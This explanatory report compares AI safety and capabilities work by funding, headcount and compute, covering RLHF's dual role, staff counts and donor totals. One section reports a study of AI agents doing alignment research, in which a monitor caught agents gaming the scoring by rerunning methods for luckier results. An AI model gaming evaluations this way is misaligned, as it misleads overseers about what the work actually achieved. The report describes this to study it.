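# The funding gap between AI safety research and capabilities work, and proposals to close it with public money or charges on developers

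## What is being compared: safety research and capabilities work

Most money for artificial intelligence (AI) pays for capabilities work, the research, engineering and infrastructure that make AI systems able to do more. A far smaller part pays for AI safety research, which is meant to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of funders, lists expected philanthropic donations to AI safety for 2026 that add up to somewhat under two billion dollars. Investment in AI as a whole runs to hundreds of billions a year, so the gap is roughly a hundredfold or more. Proposals to narrow it include public funding, rules or subsidies for safety spending inside AI companies, legal liability for harm, and compulsory charges on AI developers.

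The training of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, is a clear example of capabilities work. OpenAI ran huge amounts of text through a network of 175 billion adjustable numbers, called parameters, until it could predict the next word well. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the training took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute. Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models, and one petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that performs a quadrillion operations a second.

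Technical safety research studies AI systems themselves, while non-technical safety research concerns policy, governance or advocacy. *Safetywashing* (2024), a technical paper, compared AI models' scores on safety tests with their scores on tests of general ability to see whether the safety tests measure anything besides general ability. The philanthropic Survival and Flourishing Fund is using a prize to try to start a non-technical scheme in which developers would help inspect one another's security before a new model goes into use. The scheme would be independently supervised and would involve frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

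Alignment research is the part of technical safety research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes an early project that taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. Nobody knew how to write a formula that rewards a good backflip, so a person watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one each time. The robot learned the backflip from about an hour of these choices.

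People who compare the size of the two workforces usually count in full-time equivalents (FTE). One FTE is one person working full time, or several part-timers whose hours add up to that. These counts are less exact than they look, because careful counters can disagree about which staff to include. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work, has 217 staff across all its causes. Of the 119 who work on grants, 43 belong to teams focused on AI. Manifund adds a share of the operations, communications and partnerships staff to those 43 and arrives at 75 FTE.

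### A technique that belongs to both sides

The backflip project was an early use of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the later history of RLHF is the main reason the boundary between safety and capabilities is hard to draw. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to get more. This works well for a video game, which has a score, but badly for scrambling an egg, because the designer has to invent a score and the system is likely to achieve it without cooking the egg properly.

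Christiano and colleagues replaced the designer's score with a learned one. A second network, the reward model, scores each moment of a clip and adds up the scores. Training adjusts it until its totals predict which of two clips a person will choose. If the first clip's total is A and the second's is B, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is exp(A) / (exp(A) + exp(B)). The same kind of calculation predicts who will win a chess game from the players' ratings. The robot then learns by ordinary reinforcement learning to earn high totals from the reward model, and people need to judge less than 1% of what it does.

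The introduction to the 2017 paper gives both purposes. It presents the method as a step towards addressing "concerns about misalignment" between human values and the objectives of AI systems, and says that learning tasks without a well-defined score "would greatly expand the possible impact" of reinforcement learning.

Five years later, OpenAI's Alignment team applied RLHF to GPT-3, which could continue a text but often failed to do what a user asked. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, gave an example in *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"* (Kahn, 2022). A user who asked for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old might get back a request to explain the big bang to a six-year-old. The team hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to some prompts and ranked GPT-3's answers to others. It trained GPT-3 first to imitate the written answers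 and then to score well with a reward model built from the rankings. OpenAI named the result InstructGPT.

Some of the gains were in safety. On tasks where the answer should contain only what the user had supplied, Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, against 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked for a respectful answer, though it was no less biased. The gain in usefulness was larger. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times its size. But InstructGPT's obedience also made it more toxic than GPT-3 when someone told it to be as biased as possible. A model that does what its user intends is aligned in one sense, but it may still be dangerous if the user has bad intentions.

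OpenAI made InstructGPT the default model for its paying customers in January 2022. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) called this the first use of the company's alignment research in its product, and said the training "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had. A blog post from the time, *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), also recommended the work to "purely capabilities focused folks". Later that year OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which it had trained with the same methods and slightly different data (OpenAI, 2022). *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, treats RLHF as a routine stage in turning a raw text predictor into an assistant.

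How much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success is disputed. Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, debated this in the comments on Christiano's post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Habryka held that RLHF was nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had brought something like $10 billion into capabilities work. Christiano replied that training on good written dialogues would have worked about as well, and that ChatGPT mostly showed the public how far language models had already come. He could accept the $10 billion figure once it was clear that Habryka meant 2 to 5% of all AI investment in a year. Christiano guessed that very advanced AI would arrive one to four weeks sooner because of ChatGPT, while Habryka guessed eight to sixteen. Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's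 Bing chatbot, which he thought was commercially unviable, but the claim that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF was another commenter's guess. All these numbers are estimates, and Christiano was judging his own work, but both men thought there had been some effect on capabilities.

Classifying work as safety rather than capabilities changes both totals. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute, and turning it into the largest InstructGPT model took another 4.9 for the imitation stage and 60 for reinforcement learning. If all of this later training is safety work, OpenAI used about 56 units of compute on capabilities for each unit on safety. If it is capabilities work, the safety figure for this model falls to zero and the capabilities figure rises to about 3,705. Staff counts change in the same way. In a hypothetical company with 1,000 researchers and engineers, 100 do RLHF,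 50 study risks with no bearing on sales, and the other 850 work on capabilities. Capabilities staff outnumber safety staff by fewer than six to one if RLHF counts as safety work, and by nineteen to one if it counts as capabilities work.

Sorting work by purpose, the usual rule, does not settle such cases, because the same people often want to improve both safety and capabilities, and outsiders cannot verify either aim. Sorting by results is also difficult. *Safetywashing* found that scores on around half of the safety tests it examined closely tracked general ability and training compute. The correlation was strong for tests of alignment and truthfulness, and fairly weak for tests of bias and calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right). A company could therefore raise its scores on many safety tests by training a bigger model.

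A better test for a funding count may be whether the company would do the work anyway for the sake of its product. By that standard, RLHF was safety research in 2017, when its commercial value was uncertain, and most of it is product engineering now. Leike told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he did not expect RLHF to scale, because it relies on people being able to tell which of two answers is better. Alignment researchers now have to find ways to supervise systems whose answers people cannot judge, and counting every engineer who does RLHF would greatly overstate how many people work on that problem.

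### Where safety research happens and who sets the budget

Four kinds of institution do and pay for safety research. One is frontier developers, whose own teams, such as the one behind InstructGPT, have direct access to the newest models and the company's compute. Executives set these teams' budgets and weigh them against spending on products and training runs. Ouyang and colleagues warn that a technique with a high "alignment tax", meaning any loss of performance that comes with making a model safer, might not be adopted. Company teams therefore have a reason to favour safety work that also improves the product, which is the hardest kind to classify as either safety or capabilities.

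Non-profit organisations outside the companies get most of their money from philanthropy, and many of their budgets depend on the judgement of a few donors and advisers. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants through its own research instead of waiting for applications. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Moskovitz also funded the 2026 recommendations of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, along with the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn, after twelve part-time recommenders had assessed applications.

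University professors apply for funding to public research councils or foundations. Expert reviewers rank the proposals, which compete for a budget that the government or foundation has already fixed. Many academics take philanthropic grants for their safety work. They are freer than company staff to choose their research questions but have much less compute.

The fourth setting is government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests advanced models and funds outside research. Its nearest American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. Ministers and legislatures set these institutes' budgets, so a change of government can change both how much money they get and what it is for.

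Money also moves between these settings. UK AISI runs a pooled fund for alignment research, the Alignment Project, whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. A grant from the fund to a university could be recorded as company spending, government spending and academic research, so adding the three totals together would count it three times. The OpenAI Foundation is also hard to classify. It is a non-profit that makes grants for what it calls AI resilience, but it owns a large stake in OpenAI, so its wealth rises and falls with the company's success.

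### Three claims that often run together

People compare the pace of safety research and capabilities work because they worry that AI systems will arrive before the methods needed to control them. Users can usually still tell when an AI system's answer would do harm, but more capable systems may produce outputs too complex for people to evaluate. TIME also reports a fear among alignment researchers that such systems could develop goals catastrophic for humans. Nobody can directly measure how fast either kind of work is progressing, so outsiders count staff and money, which reflect effort but are a poor guide to results.

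Comparing the two can easily lead to the claims that the gap is large, that safety research is underfunded, and that developers should pay for more of it, but each claim needs different evidence. Showing that the gap is large requires counting the spending on each side, which depends on definitions like those above. Reclassifying RLHF can change the ratio several-fold, as with the invented company, but only a much broader definition of safety would make a hundredfold gap disappear.

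Whether safety research is underfunded depends on how much harm another million dollars of research would prevent and whether capable people are available to do it, not on the size of the gap alone. Airlines spend far more on aircraft and fuel than on investigating accidents, but that ratio alone doesn't show that they neglect investigations. Useful safety work can take relatively little compute. With InstructGPT, OpenAI markedly changed the model's behaviour using less than 2% of the compute that had gone into GPT-3. This is weak evidence about how much it would cost to solve the harder problems that Leike described.

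Whether developers should pay for safety research is a separate question from how much money it needs. Someone could believe that it needs far more money and that taxpayers should provide it, or that current funding is adequate but developers should provide it, because part of any harm would fall on people who had no say (economists call this an externality). Money from developers also raises a problem of independence. Manifund reports that the Astralis Foundation, which funds AI safety work in Europe and Asia, accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient Giving by default donates its equity in AI companies to a malaria charity, so that it has no financial interest in firms its policy grants might affect.

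## How many people work on AI safety

The most detailed public count of people working on AI safety comes from two spreadsheets kept by one person, Stephen McAleese. In 2022 he estimated that about 300 full-time equivalents (FTE) did technical safety research and about 100 did non-technical work. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (September 2025), he estimated about 600 and 500, or 1,100 in total. He listed 70 technical organisations and 45 non-technical ones (later 49), estimated the staff of each and added them up. He also fitted a curve to the technical list and concluded that technical FTE had grown by 21% a year since 2010.

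### How McAleese counted

McAleese looked for organisations using web searches and Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds. He then visited their websites and estimated staff numbers from team pages, LinkedIn and published work. He calls each result "an intuitive guess". For the large companies, he worked from research agendas and publications, and included only teams that work full time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer.

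The 2022 and 2025 counts cover different things, so the difference between them does not measure growth. In 2022 McAleese counted only work on existential risk, meaning human extinction or something about as bad, while the 2025 lists also cover misuse of AI. He also included some 80 people outside the listed organisations, most of whom he found by going through the authors on a website for alignment research. The 2025 lists have no row for such people.

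The non-technical list changed more. After criticism in 2022, McAleese counted about four relevant researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research institute at Cambridge. In 2025 he counted 25. A member of the institute's staff told him that perhaps a quarter of those 25 (about six people) worked on risks from very advanced AI, and McAleese said he could lower the figure. Nearly all of the institute's apparent growth therefore comes from a looser definition, which probably also explains some of the fivefold rise in non-technical FTE.

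The 21% growth rate for technical FTE is probably too low. McAleese had no staff numbers for earlier years, so he assumed that every organisation had always been the size it was in 2025, which inflates the early figures and makes growth look slower than it was. For example, he puts Google DeepMind at 30 FTE, so it enters the data with 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. Organisations founded by 2015 add up to 56 FTE. Five more, including OpenAI, have a founding date of 2016 in the data and bring that year's total to 108. A reader who knew the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 people, and McAleese agreed that his figure for that year was too high.

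The founding dates are firmer evidence of growth. Of the 604 technical FTE in the corrected list, 243 work at organisations founded in 2023 or later. These include UK AISI, which has 50, the most of any entry on the technical list. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, has 31, and Goodfire, an interpretability company, has 29.

### Which entries matter most

The first version of the technical list contained errors that hardly affect the result. It listed Apart Research, a non-profit that runs short research events, twice, with 10 FTE in one row and 40 in another. When a reader pointed this out, McAleese said it was a mistake. He now lists Apart once, with 30 FTE, and the total for active organisations has fallen from 620 to 604. The original printed total, including closed organisations, was also wrong: it was 645, but the rows added up to 649.

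McAleese lists 10 full-time equivalents at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, but a member of its staff estimated about 18. Correcting the figure raises the total by little more than 1%, but such a large error for one organisation suggests that the figures for other small groups may be just as far off.

The frontier developers matter much more. McAleese estimates that OpenAI has 15 full-time-equivalent technical safety staff, Anthropic 40 and Google DeepMind 30. One reader thought DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, and another was surprised that the Anthropic and DeepMind figures were so small. McAleese replied that he could be underestimating both, because the companies had grown fast and many of their staff might work on safety only some of the time. His OpenAI figure also looks low. In 2023 Jan Leike said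 that one alignment team there had about 20 people, though OpenAI disbanded it the following year.

A March 2026 newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), gives far higher numbers, which Olson called a rough estimate. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short digest of the column, she counted about 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4% of the more than 11,000 people the four companies employed. About 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves roughly 170 at Anthropic and DeepMind together.

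Olson's figure for OpenAI is thirteen times McAleese's. Six months of hiring can't explain a difference that large, so the two were almost certainly counting different jobs. Mentat complains that the column doesn't define its measure. A wide definition of safety staff could include people who block abusive accounts, write usage policies or do RLHF, most of whom McAleese would leave out of his technical list. McAleese's number is probably too low for the research teams and Olson's too high.

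The table starts from the corrected total of 604 and changes one entry at a time. The alternatives for CHAI and DeepMind come from McAleese's readers, the figure of 80 people outside organisations from his 2022 count, and the higher company figures from Olson.

| Entry | McAleese's 2025 figure | Alternative | New technical total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI | 10 | 18 | 612 |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 40 | 614 |
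| People outside listed organisations | no row | 80 | 684 |
| OpenAI | 15 | 200 | 789 |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind together | 85 | about 370 | about 890 |

The total is about 980 if we use the last row and apply the corrections for CHAI and for people outside organisations. Three companies account for most of the difference between 604 and 980, and none of them publishes the AI safety headcount needed to resolve it.

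Counting only a quarter of the Leverhulme Centre's listed staff lowers the non-technical total of 500 by about 19. The largest non-technical entry is the European AI Office, the European Commission body that applies the EU's AI law, with 50 people. If only a quarter of its work concerned serious harm, the total would fall by about another 37. Nobody has published such a figure for the office, so this only illustrates how much the total depends on one entry.

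Companies' publications offer another way to compare their work on safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), a blog post, tested the common belief that Anthropic devotes more of its resources to safety than its rivals do. It found that the safety share of Anthropic's publications had fallen steadily, while DeepMind's had risen slightly. Anthropic may have begun to publish more about its products, as the post points out, so a falling share doesn't mean that its safety teams shrank.

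### People the lists leave out

The CHAI staff member objected more broadly that McAleese had counted the people who work at AI safety organisations, and so had left out many who do safety research elsewhere. Some are academics who work on safety more or less full time but never describe themselves as safety researchers. He also thought the technical list was missing many Chinese groups. It includes only one, a team of 10 at Peking University. Some staff at safety organisations do other work, so counting them makes the total too high, but he expected the missing people to outnumber them.

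McAleese agreed that he was using the staff of safety organisations as a stand-in for the field. He gave the example of a researcher who splits the week between testing language models on ordinary benchmarks and developing alignment methods. The 2025 count leaves such a person out altogether, and he said he might add an "other" category to compensate.

Another reader estimated how many people the count missed. In 2022 McAleese had thought that fewer than 50 people were doing technical safety research in 2016, but his 2025 data showed more than 100 for the same year. The reader reasoned that if each new count finds people the previous one missed, the latest must be missing people too, and the true number is probably 50 to 100% higher. That would put the technical total at roughly 900 to 1,200. The inference is weaker than it looks, because much of the increase in the 2016 figure comes from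 assuming that organisations were always their present size. The range still includes the 980 reached by correcting individual entries.

*How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, by the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, gives a larger estimate of "a few thousand people" focused on the most important risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can compete with people at almost all intellectual work. Other websites, including EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources*, have turned this into "several thousand". 80,000 Hours cites the figure of 1,100 and calls it a possible undercount, for the same reason as the CHAI staff member. But its own definition is also wider, covering risks such as small groups using AI to seize power, war between great powers, and the welfare of AI systems that might be able to suffer. It gives no list of organisations and no breakdown,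 so its estimate is an informed judgement that can't be checked in the way McAleese's can.

Even a few thousand people would be a small workforce compared with those of other causes. According to 80,000 Hours, the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, employs 3,000 to 4,000 people, and the World Health Organization employs more than 8,000. One of McAleese's readers cited the UK's 690,900 full-time-equivalent green jobs, but another objected that most of those are not research jobs. McAleese preferred to compare the field with large research projects. The Human Genome Project involved about 3,000 researchers, according to figures he got from ChatGPT, and he took this as a sign that a few thousand capable people can solve a major technical problem.

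No one seems to have repeated the full count in 2026. If technical FTE kept growing at 21%, the corrected count of 604 would have reached about 730 by September. According to one tally, not yet published in full, 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026 alone, which suggests faster growth. Most fellowships last only a few months, so fellows can't simply be added to the FTE count, and how many stay in the field will matter more than how many finish.

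### Counting the other side

Nobody has counted capabilities researchers organisation by organisation. In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay urging more people to work on the problem, Aschenbrenner (2023) compared 300 alignment researchers with 100,000 capabilities researchers, a ratio of about 300 to 1. He called the larger number plausible, citing only that 30,000 people had attended ICML, a leading machine learning conference. A year earlier, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, had compared the same 100,000 with about 100 safety researchers, a ratio of about 1,000 to 1.

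Attendance at ICML supports 30,000 of the 100,000, and the other 70,000 are a guess. The conference also attracts students, people who apply machine learning to medicine or weather, and safety researchers. McAleese commented in 2022 that his own estimate would be far lower than 100,000, because he would count only people who improve the most advanced systems.

One of McAleese's readers estimated that the capabilities workforce was growing by 30 to 40% a year, based partly on the number of machine-learning papers, which had been doubling about every two years. At 40% a year, Aschenbrenner's figure of 100,000 would have risen to about 230,000 by September 2025.

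Counting only employees of the companies that make frontier models gives a narrower comparison, but the count still includes lawyers, recruiters and sales staff. Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows the AI industry, studied job postings at the leading companies and found growth concentrated in technical roles that help clients use AI. Engineers in those roles don't directly make models more capable. The last row of the table below therefore assumes, for illustration only, that half of the 11,000 employees are researchers and engineers who work on the models.

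| Capabilities side | Safety side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 researchers worldwide in 2023 (Aschenbrenner) | 300 | about 330 to 1 |
| The same 100,000 after growth of 40% a year to 2025 | 604 (McAleese, corrected) | about 380 to 1 |
| 100,000, with no growth | 980 (McAleese, with the changes above) | about 100 to 1 |
| All other staff at four companies | 85 (McAleese; no figure for xAI) | about 130 to 1 |
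| All other staff at four companies | 373 (Olson) | about 28 to 1 |
| Half the staff, less the safety staff | 373 (Olson) | about 14 to 1 |

The ratio is somewhere between 100 and 400 to 1 for technical research worldwide and between about 14 and 130 to 1 inside the leading companies, so safety staff are heavily outnumbered on every estimate. The company range is more relevant to the most advanced systems, since most people who publish on machine learning never work on a frontier model. That range would be much narrower if the companies disclosed how many people they employ on safety research and what those people do.

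### When AI agents do the research

A headcount is a reasonable measure of effort as long as people do the work. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that did a good part of an alignment researcher's job. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, and had to train bad behaviour out of smaller models made by other organisations. The study covered ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and jailbreaks, in which a user disguises a harmful request so that the model will comply.

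For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and the results so far, chose a method and described it in a short paper before trying it. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single high-end chip. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five safety tests whose questions the agents never saw.

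The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that went from 40% to 70% had closed half of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the test results with a geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving on only one test. They threw out methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities and barred the agents from copying a stronger model's answers.

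For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also improved the model's score on another safety test that the agents had not been optimizing for. Methods chosen with the help of that test still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 people to propose methods for the same tests. Each had at least a year's experience in technical safety research and had written a paper on one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours each and together produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the human researchers closed 20%.

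An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips for training, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, and one researcher working for eight hours would cost $1,200.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The human researchers couldn't test an idea and improve it, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so was partly due to luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero once the check on general abilities was applied, so the agents had very little to beat. The check was also too loose to reliably catch drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. With the best method, scores for following instructions fell on all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them.

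In a second comparison, more relevant to a count of researchers, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. People still had to choose the failures, find tests that measured them properly and look for cheating. A monitoring system found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that reran the same method hoping for a luckier score. In this kind of research, the scarce human skill may be designing good tests rather than devising methods to pass them.

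McAleese's method would count a project like this as the work of its three authors. Yet five agents working for 48 hours on each of ten failures could put in up to 2,400 hours, more than a full-time researcher works in a year. With enough compute, the team could also have run twice as many agents without hiring anyone.

None of this yet applies to the whole field. The agents worked so quickly because each attempt was scored, and there is no comparable test for whether people can supervise a system whose answers they can't judge. Chen and colleagues also expect some serious failures to appear only when a model works on its own for days, which would make every attempt slow and expensive.

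Capabilities teams can use the same agents, usually with far more compute, and their results are often easier to measure. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability. If so, safety research could fall further behind even in years when safety teams hire faster than capabilities teams.

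## How much money goes to each side

Donations are the best-documented source of money for AI safety, and until recently they were small. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, put total spending on AI safety in 2017 at about $9 million. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in *The Precipice* that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing risks from AI in 2020. Manifund's listed donations for 2025 total about $570 million, and its estimates for 2026 total about $1.85 billion.

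### The main donors

The table gives Manifund's figures as of 1 November 2026, in millions of dollars. Only part of the 2026 money has been distributed, so the last column shows where each 2026 figure comes from.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | its own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Manifund's estimate |
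| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | a target no longer on its website |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | the most it plans to give, across all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | a target; it had raised over 60 by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | grants recommended in its main round |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | its forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | private communication with Manifund |
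| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Manifund's estimate |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 | estimates from pledges and grants so far |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | |

Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Fieldbuilding means bringing people into the field, for example through courses, events and career grants. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

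AI has also become a larger share of Coefficient's giving. Coefficient gave over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), so roughly a third went to AI. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Coefficient is on track to give $2 billion this year, which would bring AI's share to about half.

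Much of the new money goes out in very large grants. Coefficient's biggest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, is for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, which studies how to prevent harm from models that may be working against their users, will get more than $70 million over two years. Another $10 million will help Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal in mathematics, set up an institute to interest leading mathematicians in AI safety. Coefficient approved that grant 12 days after its first conversation with him.

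Some of this money pays for work other than safety research. Epoch AI, which mainly measures how fast AI is advancing, will get $68 million from Coefficient over three years. BlueDot Impact, another grantee, began as a training organisation and has now made 1,276 small grants averaging about $7,000. Such work may help researchers a great deal, but it means that funders record more spending under AI safety than researchers receive.

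The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is much less certain than Coefficient's $1 billion. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience, a programme that covers biological and cyber threats and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of models. By November it had not published a list of those grants. Manifund cites a September report that the foundation had paid out nearly $200 million across all its programmes. The foundation would therefore have to speed up considerably to give $250 million to AI safety alone by the end of the year.

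Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy donors on where to give. Its published figures for 2025 are $60 million for AI and $75 million for all its giving, which also includes work on nuclear weapons. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, funds animal welfare as well as work on AI misuse and on cooperation between advanced AI systems, so some of its $100 million will not go to AI.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $63 million across 115 grants in its main 2026 round, more than twice the upper end of its own forecast. Jaan Tallinn is providing $34 million of this and Dustin Moskovitz $29 million. Both men are also backing Lightcone Commons, a new fund whose evaluators divide money from several donors. With Coefficient's grants included, more than half of the expected total for 2026 depends largely on the fortune of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

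### How far to trust the total

Some of the money appears in the table twice. For instance, Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. The overlap can't be very large, because removing the rows for BlueDot, Manifund, the Tactical Opportunities Fund, Lightcone Commons and the Transformative AI Fund would cut the 2026 total by $108 million, or about 6%.

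A bigger problem is that Coefficient's figures are commitments, and some of its grants last several years. If its grants run for two years on average and it pays half in each year, its 2026 spending would be half of the $409 million committed in 2025 plus half of the $1 billion committed in 2026, or about $700 million. If the OpenAI Foundation also gave only $130 million, and every row that might overlap with another were removed, the 2026 total would be about $1.3 billion. That estimate is cautious because removing those rows also excludes some money that no other row counts.

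Coefficient Giving applies its figure of over $1 billion to AI alone. Manifund's profile describes the sum as money for catastrophic risks, which would normally include pandemics, but Coefficient reports its biosecurity grants separately, at $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million so far in 2026.

Coefficient's public grants database gives a far lower figure. For 2026 it lists $287 million from the two funds that Manifund counts, less than Coefficient committed in August. The database omits the grants to Resolution, Redwood and Tsimerman. Its figures also change. The 2025 total for one of the two funds fell by $12 million within two weeks, apparently because Coefficient had changed the dates or categories of some grants.

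Other gaps make the 2025 total too low. Manifund has no 2025 figure for the Astralis Foundation, although Astralis gave away more than $30 million in its first 18 months. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, made $7 million in grants in 2025 but is not in the table. Including these grants would slightly reduce the apparent growth between the two years, but donations would still have roughly tripled.

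### Money from people who work at AI companies

The next large source of donations may be the staff of AI companies. Much of their wealth is in shares, which are hard to sell while a company is private. After an initial public offering (IPO), when the shares begin trading on a stock exchange, employees can sell them or give them to charity. Anthropic filed publicly for an IPO on 26 October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), and OpenAI has been planning one too.

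Smith cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of Stripe that the two IPOs would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If the owners gave away 10% of that each year, they would spend $37 billion annually, several times what the Gates Foundation spends. Some of the $370 billion may belong to the OpenAI Foundation rather than to employees, and the total will depend on the companies' share prices.

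The estimate covers giving to every cause, from global health to the arts. If 1% of the annual giving went to AI safety, the field would gain $370 million a year. At 5% it would gain $1.85 billion, as much as all the donors in the table together expect to give in 2026. No one can yet say which percentage is closer to the share AI safety will receive. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that he had "basically no idea" how much of the money would reach his own organisation, because Anthropic's donors are individuals who will make their own decisions.

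A large gift may take years to turn into research because someone has to find and assess the projects first. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its work. It has told job applicants that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year and might direct over $100 million. At those rates, giving away another $1.85 billion a year would take about 20 to 60 grantmakers in addition to the 43 staff already on Coefficient's AI teams.

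Coefficient is increasing its grants partly to prepare for new donations. It argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money now is worth more to them than the same amount in two years, and that a larger field will be able to use the new donations well. The argument is plausible, but Coefficient is explaining its own decision to spend faster. It also assumes that the organisations growing now will still be the right ones to fund when the new money arrives.

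Some employees will put their money into politics instead. In *The Flood*, Leicht expects newly rich staff to try to change AI policy, and worries that too few AI safety groups in Washington are ready to use the money well. Curi (2026) reports in *AI safety money floods into political races* that AI safety groups and individual donors have already spent $48 million on races in the current US election cycle.

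Election spending pays for campaigns, so it doesn't belong in a total for research. A group like Guardrails Alliance is harder to classify. It has raised $11.7 million for a political action committee and a related non-profit, and the non-profit's advocacy could count as non-technical safety work. But even adding the full $48 million would raise the 2026 total by less than 3%.

### What developers spend on safety

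The table leaves out the money that AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Anthropic could have published such a figure in its IPO prospectus, which describes the company's finances and risks to investors. The draft that Reuters reviewed in September had about 80 pages on risks but no figure for spending on safety research, according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026). Anthropic called its safety work "resource-intensive", warned investors that the returns were unclear, and said that it had to divide limited funds between compute, staff and safety.

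Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi's analysis of the company's public prospectus. Those funds are limited mainly in comparison with the company's commitments to buy compute, which he puts at roughly $800 billion. The largest of these commitments run over about a decade, and some depend on conditions that may not be met.

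Anthropic has disclosed that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety, Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The company began publishing figures on its own research with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and proposed that other developers do the same.

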